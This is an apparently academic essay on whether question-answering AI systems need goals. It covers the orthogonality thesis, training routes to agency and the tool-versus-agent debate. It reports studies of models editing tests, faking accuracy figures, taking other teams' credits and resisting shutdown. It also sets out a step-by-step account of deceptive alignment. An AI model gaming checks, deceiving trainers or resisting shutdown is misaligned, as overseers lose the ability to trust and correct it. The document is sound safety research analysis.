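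Soares's argument is more convincing for building something than for designing it. An engineer can design a bridge from facts she has at the start, but building it takes months, during which the ground may turn out to be softer than expected or a supplier may go bankrupt. Research falls somewhere in between. A scientist has to respond to experimental results, but she could describe each one to a system that only answers questions and ask what to try next.

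The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept pursuing a target. They were models with tools, in a set-up that let them act, so their behaviour is good evidence that capable systems of that kind can be persistent, but weak evidence about what a model would do if it only answered questions. Solving hard problems does show that a system has the *capability* to choose steps based on the results they will produce. Anyone who builds a pure reasoner should expect it to have that capability, and expect other people to be able to use it.

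### What the orthogonality thesis allows

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name *orthogonality thesis* for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant system could have making paperclips as its only final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

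People often cite the thesis in arguments that AI is dangerous, and it does counter the expectation that a clever machine will be kind because it is clever. But it doesn't support the claim that a system that reasons well must have goals. It covers only which goals an intelligent system could have. "No goal" isn't a point on Bostrom's goal axis, so the thesis neither allows nor forbids a system without goals. Still, the idea behind the thesis favours the possibility of such a system. If no amount of knowledge about the world commits a system to one goal over another, it is hard to see why knowledge should commit it to having any goal.

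The thesis is also only about what is possible. It would still be true if nearly every AI system people built turned out to be kind or to have no goals.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that intelligence might change a system's goals. An AGI could negotiate better if others could see what it valued and knew that it valued keeping its promises, so it might rewrite its own goals to include keeping promises. In a very competitive world, they think, such systems might end up with nearly the same goals. They think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis because a system's intelligence would influence how it changed itself. But the system in their argument changes its goals to serve the ones it already has, and a system without goals would have no reason to want a better bargaining position.

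### Whether a superintelligence would do what people meant

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have also argued from the meaning of "superintelligence". In *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* (2012), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore responds to a well-known story in which people tell an AI to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He finds the story incoherent because any system worth calling superintelligent would understand that this isn't what people meant. A machine that did it, he argues, would be too stupid to be a threat.

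In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger argues that an AI may understand exactly what people meant and still act on a different goal, because that is the goal its makers gave it. The makers have to build in the goal of doing what people mean. If they don't, an AI clever enough to understand their mistake would still have no reason, under its current goal, to correct it.

The acting hospital system could be in this position. Suppose its makers trained it to lower the reported infection count, and it now proposes to take fewer cultures. If we ask what the managers wanted, it can correctly answer that they wanted fewer sick patients. But knowing this doesn't make the system act on their wish instead of the count, just as a tobacco company can know that its customers would rather be healthy and still sell them cigarettes.

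A system can know that its goal came from its makers' mistake and still pursue it, much as people still like sugar even when they know that the taste evolved when food was scarce. Loosemore could reply that this is irrational. It would be if a goal were a belief, since a reasoner should drop a belief when it learns that the belief came from an error. But a goal isn't a belief, and the system can pursue it without believing anything false.

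Loosemore's argument is stronger for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Such a system has to interpret an instruction before following it, and it will make fewer silly mistakes as it gets better at interpreting. If training has given it the goal of doing what its users mean, greater intelligence will help it do that. Whether training has given it that goal depends on the particular system. Reserving the word "superintelligence" for systems that follow what people meant would not settle the question, just as putting goals into the definition of AGI doesn't settle whether a particular system has them.

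Bensinger's reply also casts doubt on the claim that good reasoning produces goals. If understanding a wish doesn't make a system care about it, then understanding alone may not make a system care about anything. A pure reasoner is a machine that understands what people want without caring about it or pursuing any other goal.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at finding means to a given end. *General intelligence* is the human kind, which includes the ability to consider whether the end is worth pursuing. They argue that an AI would seem to need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence and, if so, the two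 premises don't apply to the same system.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, defended the usual argument in a reply to them. The weak point in their case is the assumption that a machine able to question its goal would give it up. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could read all of moral philosophy, perhaps to predict what philosophers will do, but it would still need a standard for judging that paperclips aren't worth making. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will always approve of its goal. People sometimes change their aims after reflection, but they start with many conflicting concerns, and a machine might not.

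Müller and Cannon are right that the two abilities differ and that an argument shouldn't switch between them. At most, this shows that we can't assume a generally intelligent machine would keep whatever goal it started with. It doesn't show that the machine would come to share our goals, or that thinking about goals requires having one. The advisory system could write an excellent essay on whether the hospital should prioritize reducing infections over shortening waiting times without caring which the hospital chose.

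### Where general desires would come from

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue, more reassuringly, that intelligence doesn't give a system the desires it would need to be a general agent. They start from a standard picture of intentional action, in which an agent does what it believes will satisfy its desires. A general agent, one able to act in many kinds of situation, therefore needs desires that apply in many kinds of situation. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, can keep getting stronger at these games without acquiring desires about anything beyond the board. In their view, a system with desires in one area cannot acquire desires in another, because desires can only be reinforced from within.

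Part of their case rests on a misquotation. They give Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve *its* goals in many environments, but the original has only "goals". The extra word lets them call a system superintelligent relative to one narrow desire. The altered definition would also count a rock as highly intelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock, since hardly anything could stop it from succeeding.

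A more serious problem with the claim about desires is that it leaves no way for a system to acquire its first desire. A network that will learn to play the video game StarCraft begins with random settings and no desire to win. Training then changes the settings from outside and keeps the changes that lead to wins. If that process can produce something that steers towards victory in one game, training on a wide range of tasks might produce something that steers towards outcomes in general. Jebari and Lundborg's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to a finished system that merely thinks harder.

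Animals may give us a misleading picture of how intelligence and desire are related. Evolution selected our ancestors for what they did, so their understanding of the world developed alongside hunger, fear and ambition. Yet some parts of the human mind do skilled work without aims of their own. The visual system, for example, turns patterns of light into a perception of solid objects without trying to achieve anything. A very capable question-answerer might be similar if its training rewarded only correct answers and nothing in the process made aims useful. However, the only general intelligence we know of developed in creatures that had to act, and training an AI to act in a rich environment may prove the easiest way to get another.

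## How an answering system can become an agent

Good reasoning may not require goals, but training can still give a question-answering system goals by accident. A few lines of ordinary code can also make a model without goals part of an agent. The table lists five ways an answering system can become an agent.

| Route | What goes in | What the process selects | What can come out |
|---|---|---|---|
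| Imitation | Text that people wrote | Settings that predict the next word well | A model that continues the text of a writer with goals |
| Reward | Tasks and a rule for scoring attempts | Settings that produce high-scoring attempts | A model that tends to do whatever scored well |
| Inner optimisation | Any training objective | Settings that do well on that objective | A system that pursues a different objective internally |
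| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Forecasts, and what happened after people read them | Versions whose forecasts came true | A forecaster that influences events |
| Scaffold | A finished model, a task and some tools | Nothing in the model, which stays the same | A loop that behaves as an agent |

### Imitating people who have goals

A language model begins as a network that predicts text. Training adjusts the network on an enormous amount of writing so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Much of that writing comes from people who were trying to achieve something. To predict what a ward manager will write after the finance director refuses to pay for new sinks, the network has to learn how managers respond to a refusal.

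Suppose that in the training text 70% of these managers come back with a new argument, 20% give up and 10% complain to the chief executive. A perfect imitator will continue the exchange in the same proportions. If somebody connects it to the hospital's email account, it will usually send a new argument and sometimes complain to the chief executive. It will then be as persistent about the sinks as a typical manager, although it was trained only to predict words.

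A goal of this kind comes from the text the model is continuing, so a different exchange would produce a different goal. But some aims, such as staying alive, turn up in nearly everyone's writing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest that language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation without their developers choosing or controlling this.

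Some evidence comes from base models, which have had only this first stage of training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 base model on InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that give a model an incentive to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. When the prompt also included an instruction to keep control of whatever the model needed to finish its task, the larger model proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 60% of its usable answers. When the prompt forbade it, the figure was 25%. Training to predict text was enough for the model to learn to write such plans, though the first prompt came close to requesting them.

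### Rewarding results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces any method that raises the score, including methods the makers never thought of.

Suppose a model writes programs that pass their tests 60% of the time when it works honestly. At first, it edits the test file instead on 1% of attempts, and this always produces a pass. Suppose also that each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its success rate. The odds of editing the file then grow by two-thirds per round, and after nine rounds the model edits it about half the time. If the developers had locked the test file, attempts to edit it would have failed, and training would soon have eliminated them.

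How much this matters depends on what the score measures.

| What earns the reward | Example | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a stored answer | How many infections did ward 6 have last March? | Nothing outside the answer |
| A result in an isolated computer environment | Repair the rota program so that it passes its tests | Changing the tests |
| A person's rating | A nurse compares two pieces of advice | Flattery, or confident mistakes that she can't spot |
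| An effect on users | Staff use the system again tomorrow | Making them dependent on it |
| An effect on the world | The reported infection count falls next quarter | Taking fewer cultures |

A model can be rewarded for matching stored answers and still be a pure reasoner, although the reward favours steps in its working that lead to a correct answer, and so teaches it to plan its reasoning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them, as Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. A chatbot trained this way isn't strictly a pure reasoner, even if it can only write.

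Today's reasoning models mostly belong in the first three rows. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) says that companies typically train tool-using models with a mixture of human feedback and rewards that a program can verify. A model has nothing to tamper with when its answer to a mathematics problem is checked against a stored one, but a coding task with tools usually gives it files to change. Training may also shift to rows further down the table. Genewein and colleagues suggest that when good human text runs out, companies could train models on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

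### A different goal inside the system

Training scores a network by its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs for different reasons get the same score. Bengio and colleagues describe one result, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but unintended behaviour once people use the system.

Even a network trained on stored answers can learn the wrong thing. Suppose the answers come from an expert who is right 97% of the time. A network that always gave the true answer would match 97% of them, while one that predicted what the expert would say could match them all. Training therefore favours predicting the expert, mistakes included. That is already a different objective from the one the makers had in mind, though it isn't yet a goal, because the network may only be imitating her.

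More worryingly, the network may contain its own search, which compares options by some internal standard. Researchers call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Training could produce one because search is a compact way to solve many problems. A network that can compare rotas doesn't need to memorise a million of them. If its internal standard only concerns rotas, this is harmless, and most useful searches inside a network may be just as narrow.

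The danger comes from an internal standard that concerns the outside world and extends beyond the current answer. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how this could lead to *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training in order to protect its own objective. The steps would be:

1. Training happens to produce a network that prefers some outcome in the world.
2. The network has learned enough about AI to predict that bad answers will lead training to change its settings.
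3. It gives good answers, because a changed network might not pursue the outcome.
4. After release, it gives good answers only when they serve the outcome.

Up to step 3, the network's answers could be identical to those of an honest one, so training does not select against the hidden preference. But if the network learns only from stored answers, training does not select for the preference either. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a hidden plan would take up computing capacity that their proposed system needs for accurate predictions. Step 1 is much easier if the makers reward results in long tasks, because a preference for certain outcomes may then earn a high score. The network could also acquire the preference through imitation before any reward training starts.

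Nobody has clearly shown the whole sequence arising in ordinary training. *Institutional AI* cites a systematic review that found strong evidence for *specification gaming* (satisfying the wording of a task but not its purpose), growing evidence for goal misgeneralisation, and no clear example of an AI system seeking power with full intent. *Institutional AI* suggests that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough. If so, the lack of examples is still no evidence for the theory, and only a more capable system could test it.

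### Forecasts that change what they predict

The forecast that ward 6 would miss its infection target, discussed earlier, came true because a manager acted on it. Bengio and colleagues call this *performative prediction*, a term from Perdomo and colleagues (2020).

Suppose a company publishes forecasts of bank runs, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the company puts the chance of a run below 50%, depositors mostly stay calm and the real chance is 20%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and the real chance is 97%. Forecasts of 20% and 97% would therefore both be accurate.

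The company scores its forecasts by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% has a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if there is a run and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if there isn't. The expected losses are:

20% forecast: 0.20 × 1.61 + 0.80 × 0.22 ≈ 0.50

97% forecast: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 3.51 ≈ 0.13

| Forecast | Real chance after people read it | Expected log loss |
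|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 97% | 0.52 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.13 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.15 |

Log loss normally encourages honest forecasts, and it still does here among forecasts that have the same effect on depositors. Of the forecasts that leave depositors calm, 20% scores best, and of those that alarm them, 97% does. But a near-certain disaster is easier to forecast than an uncertain one, and the scoring rule doesn't penalize causing the disaster.

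Suppose the company tries two versions of its model on 100 such banks each. Version A announces a 20% chance of a run every time, and about 20 banks suffer runs. Version B announces 97%, and about 97 do. The company compares their prediction errors and keeps B because it is more accurate. B caused about 77 more bank runs than A, although neither version needed a preference about banks or any information that its forecasts caused runs. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that selecting versions by their errors after deployment creates pressure to steer the world in this way.

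Retraining a single model on what followed its own forecasts can lead to the harmful forecast by accident, whereas comparing versions by their realised accuracy selects for it. The result of retraining depends on the model's first forecast. If that is 30%, runs follow at 20% of the banks, and the forecast moves towards 20% and stays there. If it is 60%, runs follow at 97% of the banks, and the forecast moves towards 97%.

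Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a forecast that puts the chance of a bank run at 50% or more prompts the central bank to lend money, which cuts the chance to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 70%. No published forecast can then be correct. A forecast of exactly 50% has the lowest expected log loss, so selecting for accuracy by that measure would favour a forecaster that consistently says 50% when the chance is 10%.

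### Putting the model in a loop

A scaffold can make an agent out of a model without any further training. The code can be very short:

```
goal = "reduce infections on ward 6"
notes = []
repeat until time runs out:
    notes.add(observe_ward())
    step = ask_model(goal, notes, "What is the best next step?")
    notes.add(carry_out(step))
```

This is the kind of loop described earlier. The model may remember nothing from one question to the next, because the notes store the earlier information. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that someone could turn their non-agentic design into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. Researchers often use loops about this simple. The one in Thaman's experiments ran until the model finished or 15 minutes had passed.

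It might seem that the model must have the goal after all, because the code asks it for the *best* step. But the scaffold can avoid that question and ask only for forecasts:

```
for each option:
    forecast[option] = ask_model("How many infections next month if we do this?")
carry_out(the option with the lowest forecast)
```

Suppose the model forecasts 14 infections if nothing changes, 11 with a new lock solution and 9 with daily catheter checks. The code picks the option with the lowest forecast, so it orders the checks. If a programmer changed "lowest" to "highest", the system would change nothing and let infections spread. The goal is in the last line of the code, and the model would give the same forecasts without that line.

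A loop like this can even resist shutdown. Suppose the hospital plans to switch it off for a month of maintenance, and the options include postponing the work. The model forecasts 14 infections if the maintenance goes ahead, because nobody will be arranging the catheter checks, and 9 if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, and the code postpones the maintenance, even though nobody designed the loop to protect itself and the model has no preference about whether it runs. Staying switched on has become an *instrumental subgoal*, an aim that helps with almost any final goal. Other common examples are gaining money and computing power.

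In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their safety guarantees for a predictor don't rule out its use as part of an agent. A loop built around an honest model can still be unsafe, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build such loops. The routes can also combine. If human text has already given a model a drive for self-preservation, or reward training has given it a habit of exploiting tests, any loop built around the model will have the same tendency.

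### Whether reward training creates unrequested aims

Training that rewards whatever works might lead models to pursue instrumental subgoals that nobody requested. Questionnaires gave some early support for this. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) says that Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. However, it warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself.

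He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Hoscilowicz ran it on three kinds of Qwen3 model, each in a smaller version with 4 billion adjustable settings (4B) and a larger one with 30 billion (30B). "Instruct" models are trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length. Another AI model judged the answers.

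| Model | Prompt encourages the behaviour | Prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

If reasoning training consistently created these aims, the Thinking models should score higher than the Instruct models under every prompt. When the prompt encourages the behaviour, only the small Thinking model scores higher than its Instruct counterpart. When the prompt forbids it, both Thinking models score higher, but only slightly. The gap between the two larger models is a single answer, based on percentages that correspond to 71 answers each, although InstrumentalEval has 76 scenarios. The prompt made far more difference than the type of training. The experiment tested only what models wrote, and it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of reward.

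Thaman studied how models behave when they have tools. His tasks resemble ordinary data work, and each has both an honest solution and a shortcut that exploits the scoring. In one task, the model had to prepare data, train a small predictor and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the predictor, and submitted an empty predictor file and invented accuracy figures.

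DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share a design and the same initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good examples, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). This difference is large, but the models differ in their whole later training, not only in whether it used reward. The rates by task group are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. Each model had at most about 275 scored runs, so V3's 0.6% is one or two exploits, yet its rate is above zero in all four groups of tasks.

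Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained partly with it, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, but took them in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on harder versions. The opportunity to take shortcuts also matters. When Thaman hid the scoring files and added stricter checks, the average exploit rate across all 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their success at the tasks hardly changed.

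*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reward. It compares four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited loopholes in its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 1% that rose by 170% would be 2.7%. In one pair, the later model had also been trained on people's preferences between answers, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of that pair's increase.

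These two studies give fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning, as companies now practise it, can make models more willing to exploit a scoring rule. Exploiting a scoring rule is still very different from seeking money or resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may partly explain why some models resisted shutdown in its tests, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a later analysis found ambiguous instructions could account for much of that resistance.

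Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed tests to avoid this problem. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's computing credits or disabling a control that was about to trigger a shutdown. They varied the conditions, for example by forbidding the shortcut, permitting it or making it useless. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

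Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This pattern is consistent with models taking resources or resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task, and it gives little sign that they have a standing desire to do either. In one task with a blocked procedure, GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall by taking 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

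GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. A model can therefore be good at long tasks without taking shortcuts, at least in tests of this length. The experiment didn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether reward caused the difference between models.

Learning to exploit a score may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Thaman describes a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to exploit its reward in coding tasks with tools. In some later tests, the model also deceived and acted in ways that resembled sabotage, though certain countermeasures reduced this. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), however, reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved models' reasoning without weakening their safety guardrails. The two findings are compatible,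 because the effect may depend on whether the training tasks can be exploited, and a model that cheats on a test could still refuse dangerous requests.

These studies don't show which kind of reward is responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that companies train many reasoning models in coding environments, where the models may have learned to exploit tests directly. If training only on stored answers had the same effect, it would be much harder to build a pure reasoner with reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by training copies of a single model, some on stored answers and others on coding tasks with tools, and then giving every copy the tasks from *Instrumental Choices*.

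## How the risks of agents and pure reasoners compare

Suppose training has given the acting hospital system a goal of its own and left the advisory system a pure reasoner. The acting system is then riskier. The best-known argument for this is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

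The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A program whose only goal is to win chess games can't win any while it is off. If it understands this and can prevent its shutdown, it has a reason to do so. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it search further ahead. Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will*: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. None of these subgoals requires a survival instinct or a love of power. The loop described earlier had neither when it postponed its own maintenance to keep infections down.

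These subgoals can bring an agent into conflict with people, who need the same money, energy and computers. They also make mistakes harder to fix. An agent with a faulty goal might interfere with attempts to repair it, because it would no longer pursue that goal afterwards. A faulty infusion pump may deliver the wrong dose, but it doesn't interfere with the engineer who comes to repair it.

The argument applies more strongly to some agents than to others. An agent that has a ten-minute task and can only send three emails has little use for extra computers. Another agent might have a goal that conflicts with such steps, like staying within the hospital's rules. The argument applies only to systems that already have a goal, so it can't be used to show that an intelligent system must have one.

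### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a small example of the idea, a technician is about to switch a system off. The system can allow this, which leads to one final situation, or prevent it and then choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four situations. Allowing the shutdown is best in the 6 that give being off the reward of 3, and preventing it is best in the other 18.

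In their definition, the power of a position is roughly the best result a system could get from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that stays on can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4, while a system that is shut off gets a single one, which averages 1/2, so the system has more power if it stays on.

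The theorem covers Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. If one action leaves open a matching version of every option that another action leaves open, and possibly more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

This result depends on three assumptions:

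- The rewards depend on which states of the world the system reaches.
- The system follows the best possible policy for those rewards.
- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because developers don't choose a system's goal at random. If they give the highest reward for letting the technician switch the system off, the best policy is to allow it. The assumption of a perfect policy is less limiting, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers. But neither result shows that training a system on a reward makes it pursue that reward.

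The first assumption doesn't hold for a pure reasoner. We could still fit a pure reasoner into the model by counting its answer as an action that earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Nothing that happens afterwards would change the score, so the reasoner would gain nothing from an answer that left it with more computers or kept it running longer.

The theorem does apply to the plans that people ask for. Suppose someone gives the advisory system one of the 24 orders and asks how to get the highest reward. For 18 of the orders, the correct answer includes stopping the technician. The advisory system has no preference about whether anyone does this, but a reader who follows the plan will do what a power-seeking agent would have done.

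### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for paying too little attention to AI that only gives advice. He called such a system "tool AI", a term that a LessWrong encyclopedia entry credits to him. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

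His main example was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps plans routes far better than people do, but it has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking one.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step. Each works out which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely intermediate effects and some good alternatives. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe the tool as wanting something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

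He also distinguished a tool from a confined agent. Many discussions of oracles, as he read them, concerned an AI with its own goal that people lock in a box and force to answer questions. Such an AI might lie to get out. A tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it isn't trying to escape. However, both systems produce only text, and a person can't tell from a long run of helpful answers alone which kind of system wrote them.

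People had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and report what further data would help. He added that people could let it collect more by itself once they had seen its proposals work well. Others expected a general AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims, and suggested that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool.

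He complained that the Singularity Institute seemed to assume that AI would have goals. He found the same assumption in Omohundro's paper, which defines an artificial intelligence as something that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world." Like Bennett's definition of AGI, this one makes step 3 of the four-step argument true by definition.

Karnofsky's proposal only partly fits today's language models. A programmer can easily leave out the scaffold that carries out a model's suggestions. But the model itself is a trained network, with no separate line of code that scores the options, so nobody can confirm by reading the program that the scoring is free of other aims. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, and gave the example of a "black box" copy of a human mind.

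### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky accepted that tool AI might be the right approach, but he denied that it would remove the need for AI safety specialists. In his view, "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and the dangers appear when somebody tries to turn it into a program.

No program can examine every plan. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can check what any sequence of moves does, it took researchers about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. For harder problems, a tool will return a good plan, but which one depends on which plans are easiest for its search to reach, as well as on what the user asked for. Two tools given the same instruction could therefore return plans with very different side effects.

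People may also be unable to check a complex plan, which makes it dangerous whoever carries it out. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky imagines a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, but no human can verify how the protein will fold. A laboratory that makes the protein anyway relies on the tool's judgement as much as if the tool had run the equipment.

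One remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but then the tool has to predict what its readers will believe. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. He despairs and ends his life, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A tool that chose reports that would be accurate after people had read them could select this one. If it instead chose reports for their good results, it might tell people useful falsehoods.

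In a later comment exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky added that even "What will this plan affect?" is a difficult question. Every action has countless effects, and a useful summary mentions only those that people care about. If a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, a tool without the information that people value music may not mention the loss. Listing every changed file would make the loss hard to find.

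Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers regularly solve such problems. Google Maps doesn't think as its users do, but it shows them a map they can understand, and its makers improved it by trying it out. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a general intelligence. He mentioned the winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence about this.

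They also disagreed about whether software naturally works by giving advice. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could run as a tool and that AGI probably would too. Yudkowsky pointed to programs that act without human approval, such as a car's stability control and systems that trade shares in millionths of a second. Both kinds of AI have since appeared. Levine notes that the first chatbots replied and then stopped, while later ones browse the web and run code.

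Yudkowsky's argument about unverifiable plans is the strongest part of his reply, because it doesn't require the tool to have a goal. But it assumes that people will act on plans they can't check, and they could refuse. The hospital could adopt only the measures that its infection-control team understands, and give up whatever extra benefit the others would bring. With an agent, people have this choice only if someone has to approve each action.

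### Two ways to score a plan

The risk of manipulation depends on what the tool predicts when it scores a plan. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique pointed out that the tool could predict what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if the tool *displayed* the plan.

| Plan | Infections prevented if staff carry it out | Chance that staff carry it out after reading it | Infections prevented on average after staff read it |
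|---|---|---|---|
| A, in plain wording | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| B, in frightening wording | 12 | 95% | 11.4 |

A tool that predicts the effects of carrying out each plan will rank A first. One that predicts the effects of displaying each plan will rank B first, and it could do better by rewriting A to frighten people. If that also raised A's chance of adoption to 95%, A would prevent 19 infections on average. The second tool chooses its words for their effects on readers, so it is an agent in the narrow sense even though it can only write. A pure reasoner asked to compare the two plans has to predict the effects of carrying them out.

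*Tools versus agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, describes where the second kind of scoring could lead. An agent might start carrying out a plan to kill people one at a time, but a tool would rank this plan low, because its users would stop after the first few deaths. The plans it ranked highest would be those that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Many might also involve building another AI or asking the tool for more advice, since a very capable AI is one of the best resources for almost any purpose. Armstrong concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

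That conclusion is too pessimistic about a tool that scores plans as if people had already agreed to carry them out, because making a plan seductive doesn't raise its score. But another of Armstrong's points applies to both kinds of tool. The steps of a plan might be commands to type and emails to send, so users depend on the tool's summary to learn what the plan would do. They can't train the tool to summarise well just by picking the summaries they like, because they don't know what each one leaves out.

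Even an honest summary may describe a dangerous plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most plans near the top would involve gaining resources, because resources help with nearly everything, and most ways of gaining resources would harm people. An oracle could return one of these plans without having a goal. A careful reader might reject it, but she might have to read many plans before finding a good one, and she might not recognise every bad one.

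A commenter replied that the same argument would apply if we replaced "cure cancer" with "beat a chess grandmaster". Chess programs beat grandmasters safely by searching through moves on a board. The argument seems to fail for chess and to succeed for taking over the galaxy, so its defenders need to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. This rule is sensible, but we can't tell from it where the danger begins.

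Wentworth's list also includes every plan that would work, whereas a real system returns plans its training makes likely. A language model that has learned from medical journals will usually propose a clinical trial, even if seizing a laboratory would be quicker. His argument becomes more worrying when developers train a system to find plans that work better than any people have written, because that training rewards a plan's success and possibly nothing else.

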